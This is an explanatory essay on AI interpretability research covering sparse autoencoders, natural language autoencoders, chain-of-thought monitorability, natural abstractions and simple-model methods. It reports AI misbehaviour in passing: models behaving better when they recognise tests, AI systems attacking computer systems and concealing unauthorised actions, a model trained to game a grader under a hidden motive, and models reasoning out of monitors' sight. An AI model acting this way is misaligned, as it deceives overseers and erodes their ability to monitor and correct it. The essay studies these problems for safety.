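Researchers can also fool themselves. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and the standard analysis of the time found "activity" related to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns of the same danger in AI. Several common methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends testing each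 explanation against explicit alternatives. A false explanation is much less likely to pass a test like the Dallas experiment, in which researchers change a feature and check the answer, but this tests only the part of the explanation that they thought to change.

Barez and colleagues give a similar account of the field as of November 2026. Their survey lists incompleteness and scalability among the open problems, and false confidence from partial understanding among the risks. They are unsure whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures of AI systems, and warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

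### The laboratories change their aim

The original ambition was much greater. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, whom testingthewaters quotes, compared it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped it might even help people anticipate safety problems in models not yet built.

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved away from this goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that they are disappointed with the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including their own. They list superposition, self-repair and the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders as obstacles. Models have also become harder to study because they now write long chains of thought (reasoning written out before the answer), use tools and act over many steps. The team now picks a problem that matters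 for safety, tries the simplest method first and measures whether it works.

Their main example is a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing tests, but this was because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to calculate a pattern of activations associated with being tested, then subtracted that pattern while the model ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers had a very incomplete idea of how the model worked, but they still found that it misbehaved more when it was less aware of being tested. The subtraction only partly removed this awareness, so 8% may not be the true rate either.

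Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, said Nanda's view was that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". In its own post, the team is more cautious. It calls complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't rule out that it could work with more time and investment.

Anthropic's team followed a year later, and most of the reasons Lindsey gives are about urgency. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators need to find out why. Reading a model's chain of thought is also becoming less reliable as a safeguard. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also says that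 fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that turn activations into text look more tractable.

Both teams want results within a few years, so they would have reason to change course even if complete understanding were possible in thirty. Their decisions are strong evidence that complete understanding is not close, but much weaker evidence that it is impossible.

### The case for carrying on

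Partial understanding can reveal a problem but can do little to rule one out. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their own method found nothing wrong with a model, that would be only modest evidence of safety, because the method could easily have missed something. Testing has the same weakness. If a model does something catastrophic once in a billion conversations, a million tests have a 99.9% chance of missing it, but if the model has a billion conversations a week, it would do it about once a week.

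*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how the Alignment Research Center hopes to do better. The center would watch a model during training, detect each piece of structure as it forms, and use what it finds to improve its estimates of how likely catastrophes are when they are too rare for testing to find. Since an algorithm would make those estimates, people might not understand the model even if the approach succeeded.

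Other defenders of ambitious work worry about how researchers choose their projects. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when an interpretability method has to compete on practical tasks with methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives is whatever scored well, whether or not it led to understanding. A reply posted under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another commenter answers that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. The history of science has many examples of both kinds of progress, so it doesn't settle which kind AI needs.

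Complete understanding might also be closer than it looks. Cammarata says the image network he retrained is the first non-trivial one he feels he mostly understands. A good test of whether he does would be to predict how the network handles strange new images, and then check. He also expects AI agents to run experiments on larger models at a scale that people could not.

### What temperature does for a gas

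A litre of air contains about 25 billion trillion molecules, far too many for anyone to follow, but we can still predict that heating a sealed tank of air from 300 to 330 kelvin will raise the pressure by about 10%. The pressure depends on the average energy of the molecules, which the temperature measures, and the differences between individual molecules cancel out. If large networks have summaries like temperature, people could understand a great deal about them without tracing billions of interactions.

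In 2021 John Wentworth, an independent researcher, set out the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which has three parts. The first is that the effects of most physical systems on things far away depend on a summary much smaller than a full description of the system. The second is that the concepts people use every day are such summaries. The third is that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn roughly the same summaries. If the hypothesis is right, a capable AI system would contain many concepts that people already have.

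Wentworth and David Lorell later gave a mathematical version. Take two parts of a system, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as the air at opposite ends of a room. A summary Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- Once someone knows Λ, learning more about *X*₁ tells them nothing more about *X*₂.
- Anyone can work out Λ from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

Temperature roughly fits, since a thermometer at either end of the room can measure it. Suppose that an AI system uses a different natural summary, Λ′, which can be worked out from *X*₁ alone and from *X*₂ alone. Once Λ is known, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so Λ determines anything that can be worked out from each of them separately. Λ therefore determines Λ′, and by the same argument Λ′ determines Λ. The two summaries contain the same information, so a person who has one can translate the other.

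The result assumes that the person and the AI system make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂. It also doesn't show that natural summaries exist for the things that matter, or that a trained network uses them. A lender's decision, for example, may depend on many details of an application that don't average out.

The best evidence for shared concepts comes from systems that did not learn from people. Human concepts inside a language model are weaker evidence, since it learned from human writing. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself. McGrath and colleagues, cited by Nanda and colleagues, found that it quickly picked up many human chess concepts and then reinvented human opening theory. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh and colleagues, 2024) compared models trained on images with models trained on text, and found that better models tended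 to agree more about which things are similar. But the highest agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues say it is unclear whether this counts as strong.

Higher-level descriptions may also exist for what happens inside a model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models have a small set of representations that they can put into words and use flexibly in reasoning. Much more processing happens automatically beneath this set. Following the set would be far easier than following every neuron, and it can reveal reasoning that doesn't appear in a model's output. But unlike temperature, which fixes the pressure of the gas whatever the molecules are doing, the set may not settle the model's answer, because the automatic processing could still change it.

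### Olah's curve

If AI systems learn human concepts, they might become easier to understand for a while as they improve. Chris Olah made a similar conjecture, which fellow AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger reported in 2019. In Olah's account, very simple models are easy to understand, and somewhat better ones are harder because they have only confused versions of the right concepts. As models approach human ability, their concepts become clear and familiar, so the models get easier to understand. Beyond human ability, they get harder to understand again because they come to use concepts that people don't have.

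Nobody has measured the whole curve, and the evidence on its parts is mixed. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku relied more on concepts shared between languages than a smaller, less capable model did, which fits the curve's rise towards human ability. Among image networks, Cammarata found no dip in the middle, and Zimmermann found no rise with size. All these studies looked at individual features or neurons. A model's concepts could become crisper while the ways it combines them become more complicated, but the curve plots both on a single axis.

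The final fall matters most for the claim that capable AI has to be incomprehensible. A small experiment with AlphaZero, which plays chess far better than any person, suggests that the fall need not be steep. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from the program that did not appear in human games, and chose positions to illustrate them. Four grandmasters studied the positions along with AlphaZero's moves, and all four then did better on new positions of the same kind. Learning from AI may be harder in other fields, since these were among the best players in the world and chess has fixed rules and a clear winner. The network that adds by turning a dial also shows that people can understand an unfamiliar method once someone has found it.

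### Understanding the recipe

Timothy Lillicrap of DeepMind and Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania proposed another kind of shortcut in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019). They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects and its training procedure, while the trained network has millions of parameters. They conclude that such networks are far easier to understand through the code that produces them than through their trained parameters, and conjecture that the same is true of brains.

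This kind of understanding answers some important questions. Weight decay explains why the modular addition network lost its memorised sums, and the explanation doesn't need to describe any neuron. Feldman's theory explains why a good classifier has to memorise rare examples, whatever its layers contain. Such explanations apply to every network trained in the same way, which is a large advantage over an attribution graph for one prompt.

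But the code is short because most of the complexity is in the data. The code, the data and the random starting parameters together determine the trained network, but terabytes of text are no easier to read than the parameters. People can also know all three without knowing how the resulting network will work. Nanda and colleagues wrote the training procedure and chose all the sums, and still had to analyze the trained network to discover the dial.

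A rejected loan applicant would learn little from the training recipe alone, because "the network learned from past loans to reduce its errors" is true of every decision it makes. A better answer would identify the past loans that led to this refusal. The direct way to find them is to retrain the network without certain loans and see whether the decision changes, but doing that for every group of past loans would take far too much computation for a large model. Barez and colleagues survey methods that estimate the effect instead, for example by calculating how the parameters would shift if one training example had slightly less influence. Such an estimate could show that a handful of old defaults led to the refusal. An investigator would still have to look inside the network to find out what it had learned from those defaults and whether it would treat the next applicant the same way.

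## Explanations written by AI

Investigators can use other AI systems to look inside a network. These systems can run thousands of experiments at once and report the results in plain English. After an OpenAI model broke into the AI library Hugging Face, a researcher cited in *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) said agents now generate so much activity that people can't realistically monitor them without more AI.

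If AI-written reports are accurate, a page of text might replace the 400 hours it can take to read the computation behind a single token. Whether the page helps a reader understand the system depends on how the report was produced and what the reader can do to check it.

### Describing a neuron by experiment

In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. GPT-4 read passages in which a neuron had fired and guessed what they had in common. Newer systems use agents that also run experiments. For a neuron in a lender's model, the work might go like this:

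1. The agent collects passages that make the neuron fire strongly and others that leave it inactive. Many of the passages that make it fire mention late payments, so the agent guesses that the neuron responds to debt.
2. The agent writes new passages that change one detail at a time, and runs the model on them. The neuron fires on "the rent is overdue" and on "the library book is overdue", but not on "the rent is late".
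3. The agent drops its guess about debt and writes a new description, "the word 'overdue'".
4. Another AI model, which sees only the description, predicts how strongly the neuron will fire on each token of some fresh passages.
5. A program compares these predictions with the neuron's real activations and calculates a score.

OpenAI's 2023 project scored its descriptions of neurons with a correlation, where 1 was perfect and 0 was no better than chance. A description that scores 0.8 accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in a neuron's activation. Only a little over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, got a description that scored at least 0.8. Goodfire's agents did far better in 2026, though on a different model and with different tests.

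Descriptions of single neurons are unusually easy to check, because a program can measure when a neuron fires and nobody has to understand the neuron to calculate the score. But a good score applies only to passages like those in the test, and it doesn't measure how the rest of the network uses the neuron's output.

Explaining a refused loan would require combining a great many descriptions, and in practice an AI system would do this. Its summary would be another AI-written explanation, and there would be no single activation to check it against. An investigator could still test whether the lender's decisions match what the summary implies.

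### Turning activations into text

A *natural language autoencoder* doesn't deal with neurons one at a time. It translates a model's internal state at one token into a few short paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such translators for three Claude models:

1. They run the model on a text and record **h**, the running total that passes from layer to layer. They usually take it at one token, about two thirds of the way through the layers.
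2. A copy of the model, the *verbalizer*, receives **h** in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Another copy, the *reconstructor*, sees only *z* and tries to produce the original list of numbers. Its attempt is **ĥ**.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the error ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖². The closer the reconstruction, the more likely training makes the verbalizer to write descriptions like the one that led to it.

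Step 4 does not require the description to make sense to a person. In some early experiments, the verbalizer's text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers now first train both copies on readable examples. Claude Opus 4.5 writes these by reading a snippet of text and guessing what information a language model would need to predict the next word. A penalty during the main training helps keep the descriptions readable. The researchers acknowledge that using one model's guesses about another's internal workings introduces unknown biases.

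The researchers measure success by the share of variation that the reconstruction recovers:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²) / (average of ‖**h** − **h̄**‖²)

Here **h̄** is the average activation, so a reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The readable examples alone gave 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. Their reconstructions therefore miss between a fifth and two fifths of the variation. Some of it may be unimportant, but we can't tell from the score which part.

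### What the translations found and missed

The descriptions have led researchers to causes of a model's behavior that they could then confirm by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model wrote in it. In one, "Russian" appeared even before the user had mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

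In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum that equals 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the tool's answer. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the sum before using the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph, which traces the computation without the verbalizer, supported this account.

But the descriptions also contain made-up details. One description, for a prompt of one line of verse about a carrot, quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which weren't in the prompt. Another, for a passage about Korean history, named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were right more often than claims that appeared once. False claims stayed about as common throughout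 training, and the quality of the writing declined.

A reader can catch an invented quotation by checking the prompt, but an invented reason for a refusal is much harder to catch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured errors only for claims about the text, so their results don't show how often such reasons are invented.

The descriptions can also miss things. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the situation looked like a test, but the descriptions mentioned this less often than the reasoning did. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even the descriptions from tokens right next to the remark did not mention it.

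Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports results from an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to behave in ways it had learned an automated grader would favour, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI auditor had to find the single motive behind dozens of these habits. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% with other tools.

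This is an improvement, but a failed search is weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it has one, and an audit would find an existing motive 15% of the time and never raise a false alarm. One clean audit would lower the chance to 46%. Ten would lower it to 16% if their failures were independent, but audits that use the same tool probably fail for the same reasons. The layer also mattered, since descriptions from just before the middle of the model included the motive, while those from two thirds of the way through listed only individual habits.

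Reading every description isn't practical either. If each token of a 10,000-token conversation had a 500-token description, the descriptions would total 5 million tokens and take a person more than 250 hours to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical even to generate descriptions for every token of a longer conversation.

### Checking a report that people could not have written

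A wrong report can be as fluent as a right one, and people who ask for a report because they can't follow the network seem unable to tell the two apart. The verbalizer makes the problem worse because it is also a large language model that nobody can fully explain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could draw its own conclusions and describe structure that the activation doesn't contain.

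Checking a claim is often much easier than discovering it. Someone who can't forecast the weather can still see whether it rained. Prediction tests rely on this, and they work best when someone can observe the answer, such as whether a neuron fired.

The researchers couldn't directly observe whether a model was treating a situation as a test, so they checked whether the descriptions changed when they should. The descriptions showed signs that the model was treating the situation as a test for 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test, but for less than 1% of real conversations with users who had agreed to share their data. Strengthening or weakening a pattern of activations associated with being tested raised or lowered the rate as expected. Rewriting test questions to look more realistic tended to lower it, though some of the differences were too small to be conclusive.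 These results support comparisons between situations, but they don't establish that the true figure for the coding test is 26%, because that number depends on arbitrary choices such as how many tokens to sample.

The reconstruction is also a kind of prediction test, but a weak one for any single claim. Deleting a true claim from a description usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too erratic to identify individual errors. The test also helps check whether the two copies have developed a private code in which words no longer carry their ordinary meaning. When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information the reconstructor uses is in the meaning that a person would read.

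Interventions go further by testing whether what is described affects what the model does. Opus 4.6, like Haiku before it, seemed to plan the rhyme "rabbit" before starting a line of verse. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's running total. The line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

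A second experiment makes it less likely that such edits just plant a word. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a hidden instruction said that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common. But small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour, and the experiment did not seem to work on its public version. Even a solid result of this kind shows only that the description identified one cause, and the description may omit others.

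Investigators can also compare explanations from different sources. If two explainers are each wrong in a tenth of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in only one case in a hundred. If they make the same errors, both are wrong in one case in ten, and their agreement adds no evidence. The verbalizer and the reconstructor both begin as copies of the model under study, so they are poor checks on each other. An attribution graph is a better check because it works differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that a model may contain information it can't put into words, such as the trigger for an implanted behaviour. An explainer that starts as a copy of the model might miss this, while a method that analyses the activations directly might find it.

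Someone who reads a report without testing it is like a patient who hears a diagnosis. They may have good reason to trust it, and it may be right, but they couldn't say what would show it to be wrong. An investigator can work out what the report implies and test that. For example, if the report attributes a refused loan to the applicant's short employment, the investigator can change that entry and run the case again. An investigator who does this has question-level comprehension, even though an AI system supplied the idea.

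Under Zhu and colleagues' definition, a group comprehends something collectively only if its members can examine their disagreements. If the group includes AI explainers, its human members therefore need ways to challenge what the AI reports.

### What the chain of thought still shows

Many models already explain their work as they go, in a chain of thought. Developers rely on it heavily. They typically have one advanced AI system watch another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

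*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes two properties that a useful chain of thought needs. *Legibility* means that a person can follow it, and *coverage* means that it contains all the reasoning the model needed to reach its answer. A model could explain a refusal clearly in terms of income and debts but leave out the calculation that decided it, so its chain of thought would be legible but incomplete. Neither property guarantees *faithfulness*, which means that the text reflects the reasoning the model actually used.

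Researchers expected this source of evidence to be fragile. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warned that more reinforcement learning could make chains of thought less readable, because models would rely less on examples of human writing. Training a model to give answers that look good could also affect its reasoning text, because the same parameters produce both. In March 2026, OpenAI still found its models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". By September this had begun to change with GPT-6 Astra, whose chain of thought reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did, according to OpenAI safety documentation quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

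Tests by the UK AI Security Institute support the same conclusion. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested before it could only solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

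The main causes are ordinary improvements in AI. A network has a limited number of layers, so it can do only so many steps of calculation before it must produce a token. Writing down an intermediate result lets it carry on from there at the next token. A model that can do more within its layers therefore has to write less.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, reports that models that start with a lower *perplexity* reason better without writing. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens, which corresponds to a loss of 3 bits. Some changes to a network's design also improve reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model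 better at following instructions about what its chain of thought contains.

OpenAI notes that both abilities are imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but concludes from them that chain-of-thought monitoring will get harder as models become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. The link is awkward for developers because the purpose of the first and largest stage of training is to lower perplexity. Mills reports OpenAI's statement that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that this was unintended.

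As models get better, they explain less of their work while doing it, which gives some support to one form of the argument for inevitability. The reasoning still happens in the activations, where it is harder to read, and this is one reason Anthropic now puts more effort into translating them. The chain of thought still helps with work that is too long for a model to do without writing, though models can do increasingly long work without it.

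### What AlphaZero could teach grandmasters

People don't always need a written explanation to learn from a system that surpasses them. Schut and colleagues taught four grandmasters ideas from the chess program AlphaZero without explaining them in words.

The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's activations that separated the lines of play it preferred during search from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if it passed two tests. First, it had to fit positions from AlphaZero's own games better than positions from human games, which suggested that people didn't already know it. Second, it had to be teachable to another program. The researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which did not yet use the concept, on a few positions that illustrated it, then checked whether that version chose the stronger version's moves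 in new positions.

All four grandmasters did better in the second of two rounds without help. The first round came before they saw AlphaZero's choices and the lines it had calculated, and the second came afterwards, on new positions.

The study had four players and no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the new concepts from that of practice. It is evidence that people can learn some of AlphaZero's superhuman knowledge, but it can't show how much, because the researchers discarded concepts they couldn't teach to a program. The players learned to find certain chess moves but learned nothing about how AlphaZero's network finds them.

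### A five-page proof from an unexplained model

The same separation is sharper in mathematics. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, Anthropic published a five-page paper on 2 December 2026, signed by Claude, that settles the problem. The problem is about transformations that leave some part of a space in place. When a globe spins, for example, its axis stays where it is, and so does the plane through its equator, although points within the plane move around. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether something similar always holds in an infinite-dimensional separable Hilbert space, that is, whether every bounded linear operator on such a space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the single point zero. The paper proves that the answer is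 no by constructing an operator that maps no such subspace into itself.

According to the same post, an internal Anthropic model found the argument, researchers at the company confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. A specialist can check the five pages line by line without knowing what happened inside the model, because whether a step follows from the ones before it doesn't depend on who wrote it. Nobody can fully explain what happened inside the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, titled a section about such systems "Intellect we don't fully understand" in his essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), which is about his own company's field, not this proof.

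People can understand a result without understanding the system that produced it, and they can also understand a system without being able to follow its whole result. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They used a computer to check nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A programmer could explain how the program worked, but no one could check all of its cases by hand.

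A proof checker can show that a proof is correct without helping anyone understand it. It can verify a valid proof of ten million lines as well as one of five pages, but a mathematician who knows only that the proof passed knows that the theorem is true, not why.

A valid proof is valid even if its source is untrustworthy, but most of what people want from AI comes without a proof. An untrustworthy lending model may refuse an applicant unfairly, and the applicant may not be able to tell from the refusal letter. An applicant who asks whether the refusal was fair is asking about the model itself, as is a regulator who asks how it will treat the next thousand applicants. A lender could make its decisions easier to check, more like proofs, by having the model write a lending rule that people can read and then deciding applications by that rule. People could inspect the rule without knowing how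 the model arrived at it, but the lender would lose whatever the model had learned that didn't fit into the rule.

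## Designing models to be simple

A lender that replaces its network with a readable rule may lose accuracy, but researchers have found that the loss is often close to zero when the data is a table of facts about applicants. Readable networks are harder to build for language and images. Researchers have had to change how they train networks to get them, and the most readable ones so far need far more computing power than ordinary ones.

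### Trees and forests

Breiman (2001) is the classic statement that accuracy and simplicity conflict. Leo Breiman, a statistician, helped develop decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of simple questions, such as whether an applicant's debts exceed 40% of income. He once showed a group of Colorado judges a large tree about delays in criminal trials. The tree showed that one district was slow, and as he left, Breiman heard one judge tell another that this was no surprise.

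Breiman also invented the *random forest*, which grows 50 or 100 trees on slightly different versions of the data and lets them vote. People can read one tree, but working out why 100 trees voted as they did is close to hopeless. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F and an A+. The forests made fewer errors on all ten data sets in the comparison, which included these:

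| Data | Error, single tree | Error, forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Types of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |

Breiman concluded that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods" and advised researchers to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand why a model works.

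In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. For example, American courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs, but three rules based on age and past crimes predict arrests just as accurately. The long form also makes mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, almost three quarters of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

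Simple models can even improve accuracy, because people can see what has gone wrong. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the methods differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came when the team read the simple models, found errors in the data and corrected them.

Breiman's comparison also used weak decision trees. The program that built them chose one question at a time and never checked whether a different set of questions would have made a better tree. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that computers could hardly have done more in 1984, when Breiman published that method. Today's programs can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, even for large data sets.

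### Why many good models make a simple one likely

Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the *Rashomon effect*, after a Japanese film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. A lender with 30 facts about each loan applicant can choose five of them for a formula in about 140,000 ways, and many of those formulas will have nearly the same error. Breiman saw this as a warning to statisticians who take their chosen formula for the truth. Rudin also sees it as good news, because a large collection of accurate models is likely to include some simple ones.

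Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made this idea precise. Their *Rashomon set* contains every model *f* in some class *F* that does almost as well on the training data as the best one, *f̂*:

R(θ) = { *f* in *F* : L(*f*) ≤ L(*f̂*) + θ }

Here L is the loss, which can be the error rate, and θ is the margin that counts as "almost". If the best model is wrong about 20% of past loans and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong about at most 21%. The *Rashomon ratio* is the set's share of the class.

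A map can show why the size of the set of accurate models matters. Each point is a possible model, similar models are close together, and the towns are the simple models. If no point is more than 10 kilometres from a town, and the accurate models fill a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres anywhere on the map, at least one town must lie inside the circle. Some simple model is therefore accurate, and we can know that it exists without finding it. The argument fails if the towns are too far apart, or if the accurate models form a strip so narrow that it misses every town.

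Noise in the data tends to enlarge the set. Two applicants with identical records may have different luck, so one repays and the other defaults, and no model could have told them apart. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) traces the consequences:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error depend more on which cases happened to be in the data.
2. A complex model can then fit accidents of the training data, and it does worse on new cases.
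3. The analyst responds by restricting the search to simpler models.
4. In this smaller class, accurate models make up a larger share, so an even simpler one is likely to be among them.

Noise also narrows the gaps between models' error rates. If chance reverses 30% of outcomes, two models that would otherwise be wrong 10% and 15% of the time are wrong 34% and 36% of the time, so the gap between them shrinks from five percentage points to two.

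Breiman's table partly fits this account. The diabetes data is hard to predict by any method, and the forest barely beat the single tree. On the letters data, where a good method makes few errors, the forest made about a quarter as many errors as the tree. The glass data doesn't fit, because both methods made many errors and the forest was still clearly better.

The account also explains why an exact explanation of an existing network is much harder to simplify than the lending problem itself. A model trained on real loans only has to match outcomes that depend heavily on luck, whereas an explanation of a network has to match the network's outputs, which involve no luck. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) therefore predicts a trade-off when people explain a model they have already chosen, even where there is none when they build a model from the data. Rao's gap theorem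 applies only to the explanation, so it does not rule out the lender starting again with a simpler model.

### What happens on real tables

Semenova and colleagues tested decision trees of increasing depth and formulas of increasing complexity on 52 public data sets. In all 52, allowing more complex models reduced the error at first. After a certain point, the error stayed about the same, while accurate models became a smaller and smaller share of the models allowed. That point was often a good place to stop adding complexity.

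The search for the best simple model can take a lot of computation, so the researchers also suggest an easy test to run first. If several standard methods perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and the search is worthwhile.

*Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, an article from the business school INSEAD, describes a comparison of simple and complex models on nearly 100 data sets about subjects such as pricing, medical diagnosis and bankruptcy. For almost 70% of the data sets, a model with a few rules or parameters could replace a complex one with no loss of accuracy. The article also mentions a simple model of loan defaults that an average bank customer could understand and that was less accurate than its complex equivalent by under 1%.

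So a lender that bases its decisions on a table of facts often has no good reason to use a model that nobody can explain. But the simple models lost accuracy on about 30% of the data sets, and a lender can't know in advance whether its own data will be among them.

### Why language and images may be different

In a loan table, somebody has already decided that income and debts matter and given each a column. A photograph is millions of pixels that mean nothing individually, so a model has to build meaningful features from them before it can apply a short rule. Rudin limits the 2018 claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, and INSEAD Knowledge accepts that a complex model may be the only feasible option for images, audio and tools such as ChatGPT.

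Rudin also points to noise. If a photograph contains a chair, "chair" is always the right label, so luck doesn't hide the advantage of a better model. Rudin says the same of language, but this is less convincing for a language model in training, since many different words can follow "She went to the". The amount of data may matter more. Chance can easily hide a small real advantage in a few thousand past loans, but it mostly averages out over trillions of tokens, so training can pick up even tiny improvements, including those from memorising rare cases, which a good model has to do according to Feldman's theory.

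A readable language model may still be possible, but the success of readable models on tabular data is weak evidence for that. Researchers have to build such language models to find out what trade-offs they involve.

### Forcing most weights to zero

The most thorough attempt comes from OpenAI, where Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained *weight-sparse* models, in which almost all the connection weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). Each neuron has only a few connections, rather than the thousands it would have in an ordinary, dense model, so a researcher can follow each one.

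The researchers trained their models on Python code. After every training step, a program kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the others to zero. A zeroed weight could come back if a later step made it large enough. The program started with all the weights and typically kept gradually fewer over the first half of training, because cutting them early made the models worse. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers also let at most about a quarter of the activations be nonzero at once.

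They then wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For example, the model had to decide:

- whether a string that opened with a single or double quotation mark should end with a single or double one;
- whether to close a list with one bracket or two;
- whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines how a programmer adds to it;
- whether a line that starts a loop needs "in" or a colon next.

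For each task, another program searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task while every other part of the network stayed fixed at its average activation. A sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code about equally well. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance on the task, so those parts were necessary for it.

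The circuit for closing a string has just 12 nodes and 9 connections. A node here is a neuron or one of the channels that carry numbers between layers. The circuit works like this:

1. When the model reads the opening quotation mark, two neurons in an early layer respond. One is a detector, which is positive for either kind of mark. The other shows the type, and is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
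2. At the end of the string, an attention head looks back for a token where the detector is active. It finds the opening mark, however many other tokens lie in between.
3. The head copies the type signal from there to the current position.
4. A positive signal makes the model close the string with a double mark, and a negative one makes it use a single mark.

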